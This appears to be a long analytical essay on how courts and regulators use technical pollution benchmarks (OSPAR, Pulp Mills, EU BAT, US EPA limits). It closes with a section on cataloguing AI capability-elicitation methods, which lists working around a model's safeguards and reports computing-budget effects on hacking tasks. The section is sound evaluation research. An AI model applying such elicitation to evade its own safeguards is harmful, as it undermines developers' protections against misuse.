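A court can use a benchmark in three ways. Suppose a tannery releases 3 milligrams of chromium per litre into a river, and the country downstream sues. An international body has published a guideline under which well-run tanneries release no more than 1 milligram. If a treaty obliges both countries to follow the guideline, it is a binding rule, and the excess is a breach in itself. If the treaty only requires due diligence, the guideline is evidence of adequate care, and the court may accept the upstream country's explanation for the excess, such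 as the type of leather. If the guideline also describes how chromium harms fish, it is proof of what the upstream country should have known about that harm.

### Ireland v. United Kingdom, 2003

Sellafield is a nuclear site on the north-west coast of England. Before the British government allowed a new plant there to make fuel from uranium and plutonium oxides, consultants reported on the project, and the government released their reports with some information removed. Ireland, across the Irish Sea, asked for the missing passages under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention, which gives anyone a right to information on the state of the sea and on activities that affect it. The article lets governments refuse requests that affect commercial confidentiality, in accordance with their own law and "applicable international regulations".

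The United Nations' *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention* (2003) contains the award three arbitrators made on 2 July 2003. Ireland argued that "applicable international regulations" meant evolving international law and practice. It relied on the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement of environmental principles from 1992, and on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information that neither country had ratified (para. 97). It also wanted the arbitrators to apply proposals for a new EU directive (para. 104).

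A majority of two arbitrators held that they had no authority to apply "evolving international law and practice" because the OSPAR Convention does not instruct them to (para. 101). They accepted that states can instruct a tribunal to apply rules that are still taking shape, as Libya and Tunisia did in 1977 when they asked the International Court of Justice to consider "new accepted trends" at a conference on the law of the sea (para. 99). Without such an instruction, they reasoned, states are entitled to be judged by what they have agreed to, and "not things to which they have not agreed" (para. 102).

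The majority applied the same logic to OSPAR's own measures. The United Kingdom had abstained on Decision 2000/1, on reprocessing nuclear fuel, and on a related decision of 2001, so neither could govern the case (para. 88). Ireland also cited a 1998 statement by OSPAR ministers at Sintra, Portugal, but the majority called its general goals "plainly exhortatory" (para. 91). Ireland lost because the majority found that the missing information was not of the kind that Article 9 covers.

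However, the arbitrators said that a tribunal must read an older treaty, such as the 1992 convention, in the light of later law where it would otherwise reach an anachronistic result (para. 103). They could also use other treaties in force as aids to interpretation (para. 105) and apply outside instruments to which the convention directly refers (para. 85).

Best available techniques fit these exceptions fairly well, because OSPAR's appendix provides that the techniques change with time. A tribunal that examined the filters now on the market would therefore be applying what the parties agreed. The award also leaves open whether a document that does not bind a state can be evidence of how a careful state behaves, since the arbitrators ruled only on Ireland's request to apply unfinished law as law.

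### The pulp mill at Fray Bentos, 2010

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In May 2006 Argentina sued Uruguay in the International Court of Justice over a large Finnish-owned pulp mill at Fray Bentos, on the Uruguayan bank. It argued that Uruguay had authorised the mill without following the agreed procedure and had failed to protect the river. The mill began operating in November 2007. In its *Pulp Mills* judgment of April 2010, the Court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to notify and negotiate but not its duties to prevent pollution.

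Article 41(a) of the 1975 treaty governing the river requires each country to prevent pollution through rules and measures that accord with "applicable international agreements" and are in keeping, where relevant, with "the guidelines and recommendations of international technical bodies". Argentina read this as incorporating other treaties in full, including the Stockholm Convention and its duty on best available techniques (BAT). That reading would have made BAT a binding rule that the Court could enforce.

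The Court disagreed because Article 41 governs how each state uses its own regulatory powers but does not make other agreements part of the river treaty. The Court therefore had no jurisdiction over alleged breaches of the Stockholm Convention (paras 62–63). Technical guidelines are not formally binding, but a state has to take them into account so far as they are relevant.

But the Court still considered the techniques as part of due diligence. It held that the duty to prevent pollution requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, for example by monitoring companies (para. 197). Due diligence also requires "careful consideration of the technology" that a new plant will use, especially in an industry like pulp and under a treaty that, like this one, mentions technical guidelines (para. 223).

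The Court used the EU's December 2001 reference document on pulp and paper to judge the mill's technology. Neither Argentina nor Uruguay belonged to the EU, but both had called the document the industry standard (para. 224). Argentina argued that the mill fell short of international standards, while Uruguay said that it met European ones and was among the best in the world (para. 220). The Court noted that the mill bleached its pulp without elemental chlorine, treated its waste water in two stages, and used the kraft process, which accounted for about 80% of the world's pulp in 2001. It found no evidence that the mill's discharges per tonne of pulp failed to comply with BAT (para. 225).

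The Court used three measures of discharge (the amount per tonne of pulp, the concentration and the daily total), and they can give different answers. Suppose a mill makes 3,000 tonnes of pulp a day and releases 20 grams of phosphorus per tonne, or 60 kilograms a day. In 100 million litres of waste water, that is 0.6 milligrams per litre. Doubling the amount of water halves the concentration, but the river receives as much phosphorus as before. Doubling production leaves the figure per tonne unchanged, but the river receives 120 kilograms a day. The Court used the EU document to assess discharges per tonne. For concentrations and daily totals, it used the limits in Uruguay's own regulations and the mill's permits (para. 227), which the recorded discharges had exceeded only in a few instances (para. 228).

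The Court's reasoning on technology has weaknesses. Use by 80% of the industry shows that a process is normal, which is closer to the generally accepted rules of technology, the lowest step of the German scale, than to "best". The document was also more than eight years old when the Court ruled, and the judges did not discuss whether better methods had appeared since. Argentina proposed one, a third stage of waste-water treatment to remove phosphorus (para. 221). Uruguay replied that this would use more energy and chemicals and produce more carbon emissions and sludge (para. 222). The Court reported the exchange without saying who was right.

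The Court also saw no need to examine the scientific merits of the two countries' competing models of the river's flow (para. 213). Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented partly for this reason, arguing that the Court should have appointed its own experts. A reference document can reduce this problem because it gives judges a comparison that experts have already worked on, but somebody still has to decide whether it suits a particular stretch of river.

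The judgment also shows how practice can change a duty. The 1975 treaty does not mention environmental impact assessments, which predict a project's effects before it goes ahead. But the Court held that the duty to protect the river requires one where a project could cause significant harm across a border, because the practice had become so widely accepted among states (para. 204). It left each country to decide what the assessment must contain and did not treat the detailed UN guidelines as binding (para. 205).

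### Mining the deep seabed, 2011

A company that wants to look for minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a state to sponsor it. The Authority's Council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what a sponsoring state must do and when it must pay for damage the company causes. The Chamber answered on 1 February 2011 in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*.

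The Chamber cited *Pulp Mills* and described the sponsor's main duty as one of conduct. The state does not have to guarantee that the company obeys the rules, but it must use adequate means and "best possible efforts" to make it do so (para. 110). The Chamber explained that this duty cannot be defined exactly because due diligence is "a variable concept". Measures that were diligent at one time may stop being so as scientific or technological knowledge advances. The standard also rises with the risk (para. 117). A state that sponsors mineral extraction therefore has to do more than one that sponsors a survey.

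The Authority's regulations require sponsoring states to apply the precautionary approach as the Rio Declaration describes it. Under that approach, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration is not binding, but the regulations made this approach a binding obligation (para. 127).

The Chamber also held that precaution is part of due diligence even where the regulations do not apply. A state that ignores "plausible indications of potential risks" fails in its duty, even if the scientific evidence is still insufficient (para. 131). This sets a low threshold for what a state should have known, since a government may have to act on a credible early warning before scientists agree.

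The other passage concerns best environmental practices. The Authority's 2000 regulations cover nodules, lumps of metal ore that lie on the seabed. Their standard contract refers only to the best technology available to the contractor, so a poorly equipped company could be held to a lower standard than a well-equipped one. The 2010 regulations cover sulphides, which form around hot springs on the ocean floor, and require "best environmental practices" without this limit. The Chamber took the newer wording as a sign that the Authority's members had become convinced, as knowledge advanced, that sponsoring states should apply such practices in general (para. 136). It would therefore read the older regulations in the light of the newer ones unless there was a specific reason not to (para. 137). In its press release, the court stated the result more firmly, describing the obligation as "equally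 applicable" to nodules (ITLOS 2011).

A state that had sponsored a nodule survey in 2005 thus had a stricter duty by 2011, although the Authority did not amend the nodule regulations to include best environmental practices until 2013. The Chamber interpreted the law more boldly than the OSPAR arbitrators, because it applied a rule to a mineral that the rule does not mention. But the Authority had adopted both sets of regulations, whereas Ireland had relied on a treaty that neither it nor the United Kingdom had ratified.

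### The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

The Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for an advisory opinion on climate change, which the tribunal gave on 21 May 2024 (ITLOS, *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31*, 2024). The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention greenhouse gases, but the judges held that greenhouse gas emissions from human activity are pollution of the marine environment because they warm and acidify the sea. States must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control these emissions.

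This is a duty of due diligence. According to the summary in the CMLCMI Database, a collection of maritime law decisions, the Tribunal called the standard stringent because emissions carry high risks of serious and irreversible harm. What a state must do may vary with its capabilities and resources, but whether a measure is necessary is an objective question that depends on the best available science and relevant international rules and standards, among other things. So a government can be in breach even if it sincerely believes a small cut in emissions is enough.

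The Tribunal relied on the IPCC's reports for the science. Tomas Heidar, one of its judges, quotes the Tribunal's finding that these reports contain the best available science on climate change and ocean acidification and reflect the scientific consensus. The international rules include the Paris Agreement, but the Tribunal held that a state does not meet its duty under the law of the sea simply by complying with that agreement.

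*“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States*, an analysis on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, describes the Tribunal's use of outside rules in its opinion as selective. It also notes that the judges addressed only the duties, not the legal consequences of breaching them (para. 148).

In a declaration attached to the Tribunal's opinion, Judge Kittichaisaree (2024) hoped that the opinion would inform the two other climate opinions that international courts were then preparing. The International Court of Justice delivered one of these, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), on 23 July 2025. The judges followed the Tribunal in relying on the IPCC, and held that the Paris Agreement requires stringent due diligence of states when they cut emissions.

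The Court also applied due diligence under customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states and binds them without a treaty. Every state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. International rules and standards (paras 287–289) are only one factor in how much care a state must take, so a state with few resources can point to its limited capabilities (paras 290–292) to explain why it has not met those rules and standards.

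The Court gave weight to decisions of the Conferences of the Parties, the governing assemblies of the climate treaties, even though most of these decisions are not binding in themselves. For example, the Paris Agreement's temperature goal names both 2°C and 1.5°C, but the parties emphasized 1.5°C in later decisions. The Court relied on these decisions when it concluded that 1.5°C had become the parties' agreed primary goal. A government can now hardly defend its pledge by showing that it would be enough to limit warming to 1.9°C.

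In both opinions, the IPCC's reports serve mainly as proof of knowledge. The customary duty applies only where there is a risk of significant harm, which the Court assesses by how foreseeable and how severe the harm would be. Given these reports, a state can no longer argue that it could not have foreseen the effects of its emissions. The reports are less useful for showing whether a state has taken adequate care, because they do not determine what share of global emissions cuts each state should make.

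Unlike the Tribunal, the International Court of Justice also considered the consequences of a breach. The state must stop the wrongful conduct and may have to pay compensation. But a country that sues must prove more than that a government knew the risk and took too little care. It must also show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the damage, which judges must assess on the facts of each case.

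### Can a court use a document that a state never accepted?

The main objection to courts using these benchmarks is the one the OSPAR arbitrators raised, that states answer only for what they have agreed to. If judges interpret a vague phrase such as "due diligence" using an EU document or a conference decision, a government may owe far more than it signed up for. It may have had no part in writing the document and no chance to decline it. The objection is more pressing on Christina Voigt's reading of the 2025 opinion, that states have lost much of their freedom to decide what due diligence requires.

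The objection has different force for different benchmarks, because governments had very different roles in making them.

| Benchmark | Role of the states concerned | How the judges used it |
|---|---|---|
| OSPAR Decision 2000/1 | The United Kingdom could vote and abstained | They did not apply it as law |
| EU document on pulp and paper, 2001 | Argentina and Uruguay were outside the EU, but both called it the industry standard | Evidence of adequate care |
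| Seabed regulations for sulphides, 2010 | The Authority's member states adopted them | Evidence of the care due for other minerals |
| IPCC reports | Member governments approve the summaries line by line | Proof of what states should have known |

Defenders of the courts can reply that the states did consent, because they chose an open term when they could have written a fixed duty. In *Pulp Mills* the Court recalled an earlier ruling that the parties to a treaty may intend some of its words to have a meaning "capable of evolving" (para. 204). Heidar makes a similar point about the law of the sea, whose general terms allow it to govern problems that its drafters did not have in mind. The 1975 river treaty also requires its parties to keep their rules in line with technical guidelines.

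This reply justifies judges in looking beyond the treaty, but not in choosing any document they like. A state that agrees to take reasonable care has not agreed to follow whatever a foreign committee publishes. EU experts decide what is economically viable for European industry, but a mill in a poorer country may face higher borrowing costs and have nobody nearby to repair its equipment. A court that applied the European figures there without adjustment would impose a rule that no legislature or treaty conference had adopted for that country.

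A better reply is that the EU document was evidence and did not bind Uruguay as a rule. A national court deciding whether a surgeon was careless will consult medical textbooks, even though the surgeon never signed them, because they show what competent surgeons do. The surgeon can still show that the patient was unusual or that the textbook was out of date. Similarly, a state that departs from a document like the EU's can defend itself by giving reasons.

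But the distinction only protects a state that can produce such reasons. If one side relies on a long technical document and the other cannot afford experts to contest it, the document may determine the outcome just as a rule would. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. In *Pulp Mills*, the complaining country had that burden and failed to meet it for lack of evidence.

In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that compliance with the climate treaties suggests that a state substantially complies with its customary duties. A state outside the treaties may also meet those duties if it cooperates with the parties in an equivalent way, but it must show that its policies conform to them. The United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, is the largest emitter that this requirement could affect.

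Critics can say that the Court has let a treaty bind a state that refused it. The Court answers that the duty comes from custom, which a state cannot leave by withdrawing from a treaty, and that the treaty only makes compliance easier to show. This answer is sound for the duty itself. Reversing the burden of proof is harder to justify, since a state outside the treaty must prove what a member can largely take for granted.

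The objection about consent is weakest when a court uses a benchmark as evidence of what is known. Greenhouse gases warm the planet whether or not any government consents. A government that thinks newer studies contradict the IPCC can still submit those studies to the court.

The objection to using a benchmark as evidence of adequate care is strongest where a state has used a treaty's own procedure to decline the measure. Suppose Ireland had sued the United Kingdom over Sellafield's discharges, rather than over documents, and had offered Decision 2000/1 as evidence of what adequate care required. Twelve governments had supported the decision, which suggests that they thought less polluting options were available. But the United Kingdom had abstained, and it would have gained very little by doing so if judges could apply the decision anyway. A reasonable compromise would let judges use the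 technical findings behind such a decision, for instance that another method works at a certain cost, but not the vote itself or the deadline. The state would then have to address those findings, but would not have to follow a political choice that it had declined.

None of the five rulings had to resolve this difficulty. The judges in *Pulp Mills* used the EU document to clear Uruguay, the OSPAR arbitrators ruled for the United Kingdom, and the three advisory opinions did not assess any particular state's conduct. No judge in these cases found a state in breach because it fell short of a technical document that it had never accepted. A state accused of this could argue that the document was made for other conditions, was out of date or was beyond its means, but *Pulp Mills* gives little guidance on how strong such a defence must be.

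## Do maintained benchmarks raise standards in practice?

Pollution from large European factories has fallen a great deal since the EU tied permits to the best available techniques (BAT), but the best-documented part of the fall comes from limits that lawmakers wrote into legislation. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)* (2020) estimates that the monetary value of the harm from these factories' air pollution, mostly harm to health, more than halved in about a decade, to just under €100 billion in 2017. Damage fell in 19 of the 21 sectors examined, by up to 73%, and rose only for waste incineration and intensive pig and poultry farming. The economy grew over the same period, so lower output cannot explain the trend.

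The Commission could not easily tell how much of this was due to the directive. Nobody had fully forecast what emissions would have been without it, earlier directives were still having an effect, and some companies had changed fuels. By 2020 the four-year deadline for updating permits had passed for only the first eight of the 17 sets of BAT conclusions.

For large combustion plants, which account for most of the improvement, analysts could separate the causes using decomposition. Suppose a country's power stations burn 100 units of fuel and emit 10 kilograms of sulphur dioxide per unit, or 1,000 kilograms in total. Ten years later they burn 80 units and emit 4 kilograms per unit, or 320 kilograms. If only fuel use had changed, emissions would have been 800 kilograms, so burning less fuel explains 200 of the 680 kilograms saved. The other 480 come from lower emissions per unit, which analysts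 then divide between cleaner fuels and better equipment. The Commission reports that a full analysis of this kind found that emission limits were the main cause of the reductions.

Those limits were fixed numbers. The limits in an older directive applied from 2008, and those in the 2010 directive applied to these plants from 2016. The BAT conclusions for large combustion plants did not bind existing plants until August 2021, four years after the data end. The EU's clearest success is therefore evidence that binding limits work, but it is little evidence of whether regular updating adds anything.

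### Steel, power stations and missing data

The Commission also ordered two studies of BAT conclusions themselves. One looked back at iron and steel, where authorities had already updated the permits. It estimated benefits of €932 million a year, about ten times the annual investment cost of €90 million. Total compliance costs, including monitoring, were about €134 million a year, or 0.1% of the industry's turnover. But the conclusions affected only about 20% of the sector's processes. The Commission suggests the conclusions may have been too lenient, because experts did most of the work on them before the 2010 directive and its stricter guidance existed. Most steel companies also declined to cooperate with the study, which makes its figures less certain.

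The other study predicted that the 2017 conclusions would reduce emissions at about 72% of large plants that burn solid fuels, with benefits between 2.5 and 5.8 times the investment costs in 2025. The estimate was made before the permits changed, so it shows what the conclusions should achieve if plants comply.

Evidence on water is weaker. Factories' direct releases, especially of heavy metals, have fallen, but releases through shared treatment works have stayed roughly level for ten years. Once industrial waste water has mixed with household sewage, it is hard to tell which law affected the releases.

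The main source for all these trends is the European pollutant register, in which operators report the total amount of each pollutant they release each year. The European Commission (2022), in an annex to the impact assessment for the revised directive, calls it the most important reporting tool for tracking reductions. But a factory that halves its production can halve its reported total without improving its technique. Permits limit concentrations instead, and the EU has no central data on whether plants comply with those limits. The 2020 evaluation assumed that they do.

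Other countries have similar gaps. In 2019 the OECD published the first comprehensive comparison of how governments evaluate industrial emissions policies, covering the EU and nine countries, including the United States, China, India, Korea and Chile. It found that many countries lack the data needed to judge their BAT policies properly. Analysts can make before-and-after comparisons almost anywhere that has a pollutant register, but to identify a benchmark's effect they also need to know what each plant produced, which techniques it used and when its permit changed.

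### Where permits fall within the ranges

Before the 2024 revision, authorities mostly chose the lenient end of the BAT emission ranges. Consultants who sampled permits for cement kilns and electric steel furnaces found that only about 15% of the limits were stricter than the lenient end. In its 2022 proposal for the revision, the European Commission said that 75% to 85% of limits were set at the lenient end. Some countries had recommended or prescribed this end in national guidance or general rules.

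Derogations, which let a plant exceed the range, were less common. In the iron, steel and glass industries, 15 member states granted them to 82 of about 780 installations, just over 10%. Many applied to only one BAT conclusion.

The benchmark tightened permits because the lenient end of its range was usually stricter than the limit it replaced, but it mainly raised the requirements for the worst plants. If a new range runs from 65 to 150 milligrams and every permit sets the limit at 150, a plant that used to emit 200 must improve, while one that emits 140 need not change. The European Commission's *Annex 8* to the 2022 impact assessment accordingly lists as the first problem that the directive "has not been as effective as it could be".

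### American water limits from the 1970s

The United States has tied limits on industrial water pollution to technology since the Clean Water Act of 1972. For toxic pollutants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must base national limits on the "best available technology economically achievable" for each industry, and permit writers apply these limits to individual factories. The law requires EPA to review the limits at least every five years and the guidelines behind them every year, and to revise them "if appropriate". On paper, this timetable is tighter than the EU's eight-year cycle.

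The results have been much worse for US industrial water pollution limits. The Environmental Integrity Project's *61 Groups Demand That EPA Update Industry Water Pollution Technology Standards* reports that, as of 2021, EPA had not updated the limits for 39 of 59 industries in more than 30 years, and 17 sets dated from the 1970s. The limits for cement works dated from 1977 and those for oil refineries from 1985. EPA had never revised the 1974 limits for rubber manufacturing. The group campaigns for stricter limits, but it took the dates from federal regulations.

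Old limits can be lax if technology has improved since they were set, as it had in at least one industry. The national limits for slaughterhouses had not changed since 2004, but the cleanest plants released less than a third as much nitrogen as the industry average, according to EPA data cited by the group.

Environmental organisations went to court over seven industries, including oil refining, fertilisers and plastics. The Ninth Circuit's *Waterkeeper Alliance v. USEPA* (2025) explains that in its reviews EPA ranked all 59 industries by the pollution they reported, examined the highest-ranked ones further, and left the limits for most of the others unchanged. The agency did not consider at this stage whether better treatment had become available.

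A ranking like this can direct effort to the wrong industry. Suppose one industry discharges 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant and new equipment could remove 5% of it, while another discharges 300 tonnes and new equipment could remove 60%. The first ranks higher, but revising its limits would cut discharges by 50 tonnes, compared with 180 tonnes for the second.

The reported data also left out the factories that discharge into public treatment works. There are about 129,000 of these, compared with 35,000 to 45,000 that discharge directly. The data contained little about pollutants that the existing limits did not cover. For instance, only 9 of 331 facilities classed as refineries reported their total nitrogen. As a result, the data could lack the evidence that an outdated limit needed updating. Congress's audit office had raised many of the same criticisms in 2012.

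In June 2025 the judges ruled two to one that EPA's refusal to revise the seven sets of limits was arbitrary, and sent the decision back. The dissenting judge thought the case belonged in a lower court. The majority did not order new limits. EPA may leave an outdated limit in place if it lacks the resources to revise everything, provided it considers advances in technology and gives adequate reasons.

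EPA's actions since then have mostly loosened or delayed requirements. In September 2025 it decided not to adopt the stricter slaughterhouse limits it had proposed in January 2024, and eight groups sued (Bloomberg Law, *Groups Challenge EPA Refusal to Limit Slaughterhouse Pollution*, 2025). The limits for power stations, by contrast, changed in 2015, 2020 and 2024 (National Law Review, *EPA Must Reconsider Developing ELGs for Seven Industries*, 2025), but in December 2025 EPA extended deadlines in the 2024 version (EPA, *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards*, 2025). Frequent revision does not necessarily make a rule stricter.

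Where no national limit covers a pollutant, a permit writer can still set a limit for a particular factory. EPA had issued guidance on doing this for PFAS, the family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOS, but withdrew it in September 2026. Environmental groups fear that permit writers will now be more reluctant to restrict these chemicals, according to *EPA pulls guidance to address PFAS in wastewater permits* (Wallace, 2026).

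### The air permit clearinghouse

American law relies less on national committees to control air pollution from major plants. When a company wants to build or substantially modify one in an area with clean air, a state or local agency usually decides case by case what counts as the "best available control technology". In areas that fail national air standards, the plant must meet the "lowest achievable emission rate".

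The Clean Air Act requires EPA to run a database of past decisions, the *RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse (RBLC)*, to help agencies learn from each other. (The initials stand for the two standards above and a third, "reasonably available control technology", for existing plants in areas with poor air.) An official considering a new boiler can search by process and pollutant for the limits other agencies have set, the control methods they accepted and, where available, the permits themselves. If three similar boilers have a limit of 20 units and the applicant asks for 40, the official can ask the company to explain the difference.

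One state's strict permit can influence the next decision elsewhere as soon as it is in the clearinghouse, without a committee having to agree on a new edition. Coverage began in 1980 and EPA keeps old entries, so users can also see how limits have changed. But the entries are examples, and an agency may reach a different conclusion if it has reasons.

The database is weak because it depends on agencies to send in their decisions. E&E News' *Strong opinions, shaky data in arguments over permitting* reported around 2015 that many states had almost stopped using it because of its shortcomings. Nevada did not track what share of its permits it entered. In April 2019, the association of state and local air agencies told EPA that the system urgently needed upgrading (NACAA 2019). EPA has since provided a new search tool, but the federal data catalogue lists the frequency of updates as irregular.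 EPA's description gives no figure for the share of permits in the database.

Without that figure, an official cannot tell whether the strictest limit in the search results is the strictest in the country. If ten boilers have permits and the database lacks the two with the lowest limits, a company can present the third-lowest limit as the best anyone has achieved. If the official accepts it, the new permit becomes another precedent for the weaker limit. Missing permits from the middle of the range would do much less harm.

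### Do benchmarks discourage invention?

Critics of BAT rules argue that they spread existing techniques but give companies little reason to invent better ones. A factory that develops a cleaner process gains nothing from emitting far less than its limit allows, and may even lose, because its results can be used as evidence for a stricter limit at the next review. The 2020 evaluation largely accepts the criticism, describing BAT as inherently "backward looking" because a technique must already be in commercial use to qualify. It also found that very few operators had used a provision that relaxed limits for nine months while they tested an emerging technique.

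The argument is weaker for companies that sell pollution equipment. Once a filter's performance becomes the basis for limits across the EU, every plant that falls short is a potential customer. The Commission concludes that the directive has enlarged the market for these techniques, including in countries outside the EU that borrow from its documents. It also concludes that some techniques once listed as emerging became BAT at the next review. Equipment suppliers' associations sit in the expert groups, where they can put forward their members' products.

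The strength of this incentive depends on how authorities use the range. If nearly all limits for coal plants are set at 150 milligrams, a supplier whose catalyst achieves 65 can sell only to plants that cannot yet meet 150, and cheaper equipment may be enough for them. The permit figures therefore support the critics more than the directive's design does. The 2024 revision, with its strictest-achievable rule and innovation centre, should improve the incentive, but it is too recent to have produced results.

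The evidence on both sides is thin. The Commission's finding that the directive stimulated innovation "to some degree" rests largely on the opinions of interested parties and on how the law is meant to work, and the Commission rates its certainty only as medium. The evidence that the directive spread existing techniques is stronger, since permits did tighten. EU rules also helped to spread the mercury-free chlorine process, which was decades old by then. An outdated benchmark does not spread even existing techniques. Some slaughterhouses in the United States already have modern treatment, but the national limits give the others no reason to adopt it.

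### What kept some benchmarks current

The schemes in the table all provide for updates, but their records differ widely.

| Benchmark | What prompts an update | Who does the work | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU BAT conclusions | Eight-year target for each document | A permanent bureau with expert groups | 17 sets adopted by 2020, often late |
| Stockholm guidelines | Expert meetings at least every two years | Nominated experts and a secretariat | Regular updates, mainly for newly listed chemicals |
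| OSPAR measures for factories | Periodic reviews of all measures | Governments that volunteer to lead | Mostly set aside, seldom updated |
| US water limits | Annual and five-yearly reviews | EPA, as its priorities allow | 39 of 59 were over 30 years old in 2021 |
| US air clearinghouse | Each new permit | State and local agencies | New entries since 1980, with unknown gaps |

Legal force does not explain the differences, since the American water limits are binding but old, while experts regularly revisit the Stockholm guidelines, which are advisory. A short review period is not enough either, because the American limits have the shortest one and are still old.

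The benchmarks that stayed more current had people whose regular job was to prepare the next version. In the EU a review normally ends with a new text, whereas EPA's annual review usually ends with a decision not to start one. The 2020 evaluation cites an estimate of €5–10 million for each EU reference document, so reviewing all 31 in eight years would cost roughly €20–40 million a year. A legislature that sets a deadline without such a budget should expect results closer to EPA's.

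Routine collection of evidence also seems to matter. EU expert groups request data from individual plants at every review, including the best performers. EPA based its ranking on reports that contained no information about available technology, and the clearinghouse depends on agencies to contribute. Outside pressure is a poor substitute, since the American groups had to sue for an order to reconsider seven sets of limits, and EPA may still keep them.

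Five schemes are too few to prove that any of these features causes a benchmark to stay current. Governments that want strict limits may also be the ones that pay for staff and data, in which case political support would explain both. The slaughterhouse limits fit that explanation, because EPA had already done the technical work when a new administration abandoned them.

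## What would a catalogue of AI elicitation practice contain?

An elicitation catalogue would be a public list, kept up to date, of adequate methods for finding out what an AI model can do. Its compilers could start from guides that governments and research organisations have published since 2024. They would also need evidence of what each method achieves and costs, like the evidence EU experts collect about filters and catalysts. For AI testing, this evidence is recent and covers only some methods.

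### How one model can get several scores

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a practice computer with a deliberate security flaw. If they ask a bare question, the model can only describe what it would try. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes ways to get more out of a model in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* and in an older post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. For the practice computer, testers could do the following:

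- write a better prompt, which tells the model to plan the attack and split it into steps;
- provide tools such as a command line, so that the model can run code and read the error messages;
- build a scaffold, which is software that queries the model repeatedly, passes back the results and so turns the model into an agent;
- allow repeated attempts, or generate several answers and pick the best;
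- raise the computing budget, which testers usually count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes;
- fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on similar exercises;
- work around its safeguards, since developers train models to refuse some harmful requests.

The number of attempts testers allow can greatly change a model's score. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its expected score with one attempt is 20%. If testers allow five independent attempts and count the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The higher figure better describes the danger from an attacker who can see whether an attack has worked and keep trying, while the lower one is more useful for someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

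### What larger computing budgets reveal

Testers normally cap an agent's tokens, steps or spending to keep tests cheap and comparable. Until late 2025 the cap seldom changed the results much, because most models got stuck early and made no progress with extra budget. UK AISI and the AI security firm Irregular checked whether this was still true, and published the results in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking exercises. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps.

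Newer models kept solving more tasks as the budget grew, while older ones gained less. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which makes further gains expensive. If each doubling adds four points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, adds about 17 points, and another 17 would take a budget of a billion tokens. UK AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average at the 50 million limit, so a test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost about $10,000. At a billion tokens, it could cost $200,000.

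The March study covered only hacking, and its samples were too small to give precise success rates. UK AISI also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffolds. *More compute, more capability* describes similar tests that UK AISI later ran in other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two sets of programming tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tests, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak.

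The token cap also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, defined in this study as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For hacking tasks, the horizon of the best models was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A regulator who demanded extra safeguards above a horizon of 8 hours would therefore require them for these models under the larger budget but not the smaller one. In one simulated network, models completed an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours only when the budget was at least 30 million tokens, so testers with a cap of 10 million would have reported that no model could do it.

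UK AISI also cites an older estimate that elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computing power. This estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models gain more from a large computing budget than older ones did. The 2026 studies varied the computing budget, so they do not show how much a current model would gain from better prompts or fine-tuning.

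### Five guides

UK AISI wrote its protocol to standardise elicitation across its own teams. The accompanying checklist includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study and keeping tuning and test data separate. Researchers should also record failed ideas so that colleagues do not repeat them. UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms, which a working group coordinates.

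METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models can act on their own, published version 0.1 of an example protocol in March 2024. METR wanted a procedure that a small team could finish in about a month with a few million dollars. Testers improve the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning on development tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks. They have done enough elicitation if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the test results.

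METR gives each task a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it, so a task that takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour gets at least $1,600. UK AISI later found that in hacking and programming, the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, which supports this rule. A fixed cap would therefore cut off the longest tasks first.

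Another part of METR's protocol is out of date. METR combined the results on all tasks into one time horizon and judged that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. It did not think it could defend a mapping from higher scores to safety measures. UK AISI calculated its figure of 14 hours differently, but the best models clearly exceed one hour.

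*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), by the US research institute RAND, is broader. Its suggestions for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI) cover both benchmark tests and studies of how much AI helps people, in four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. RAND borrowed practices from fields such as psychology, economics and biology, and wrote partly for companies that must evaluate their models under EU law.

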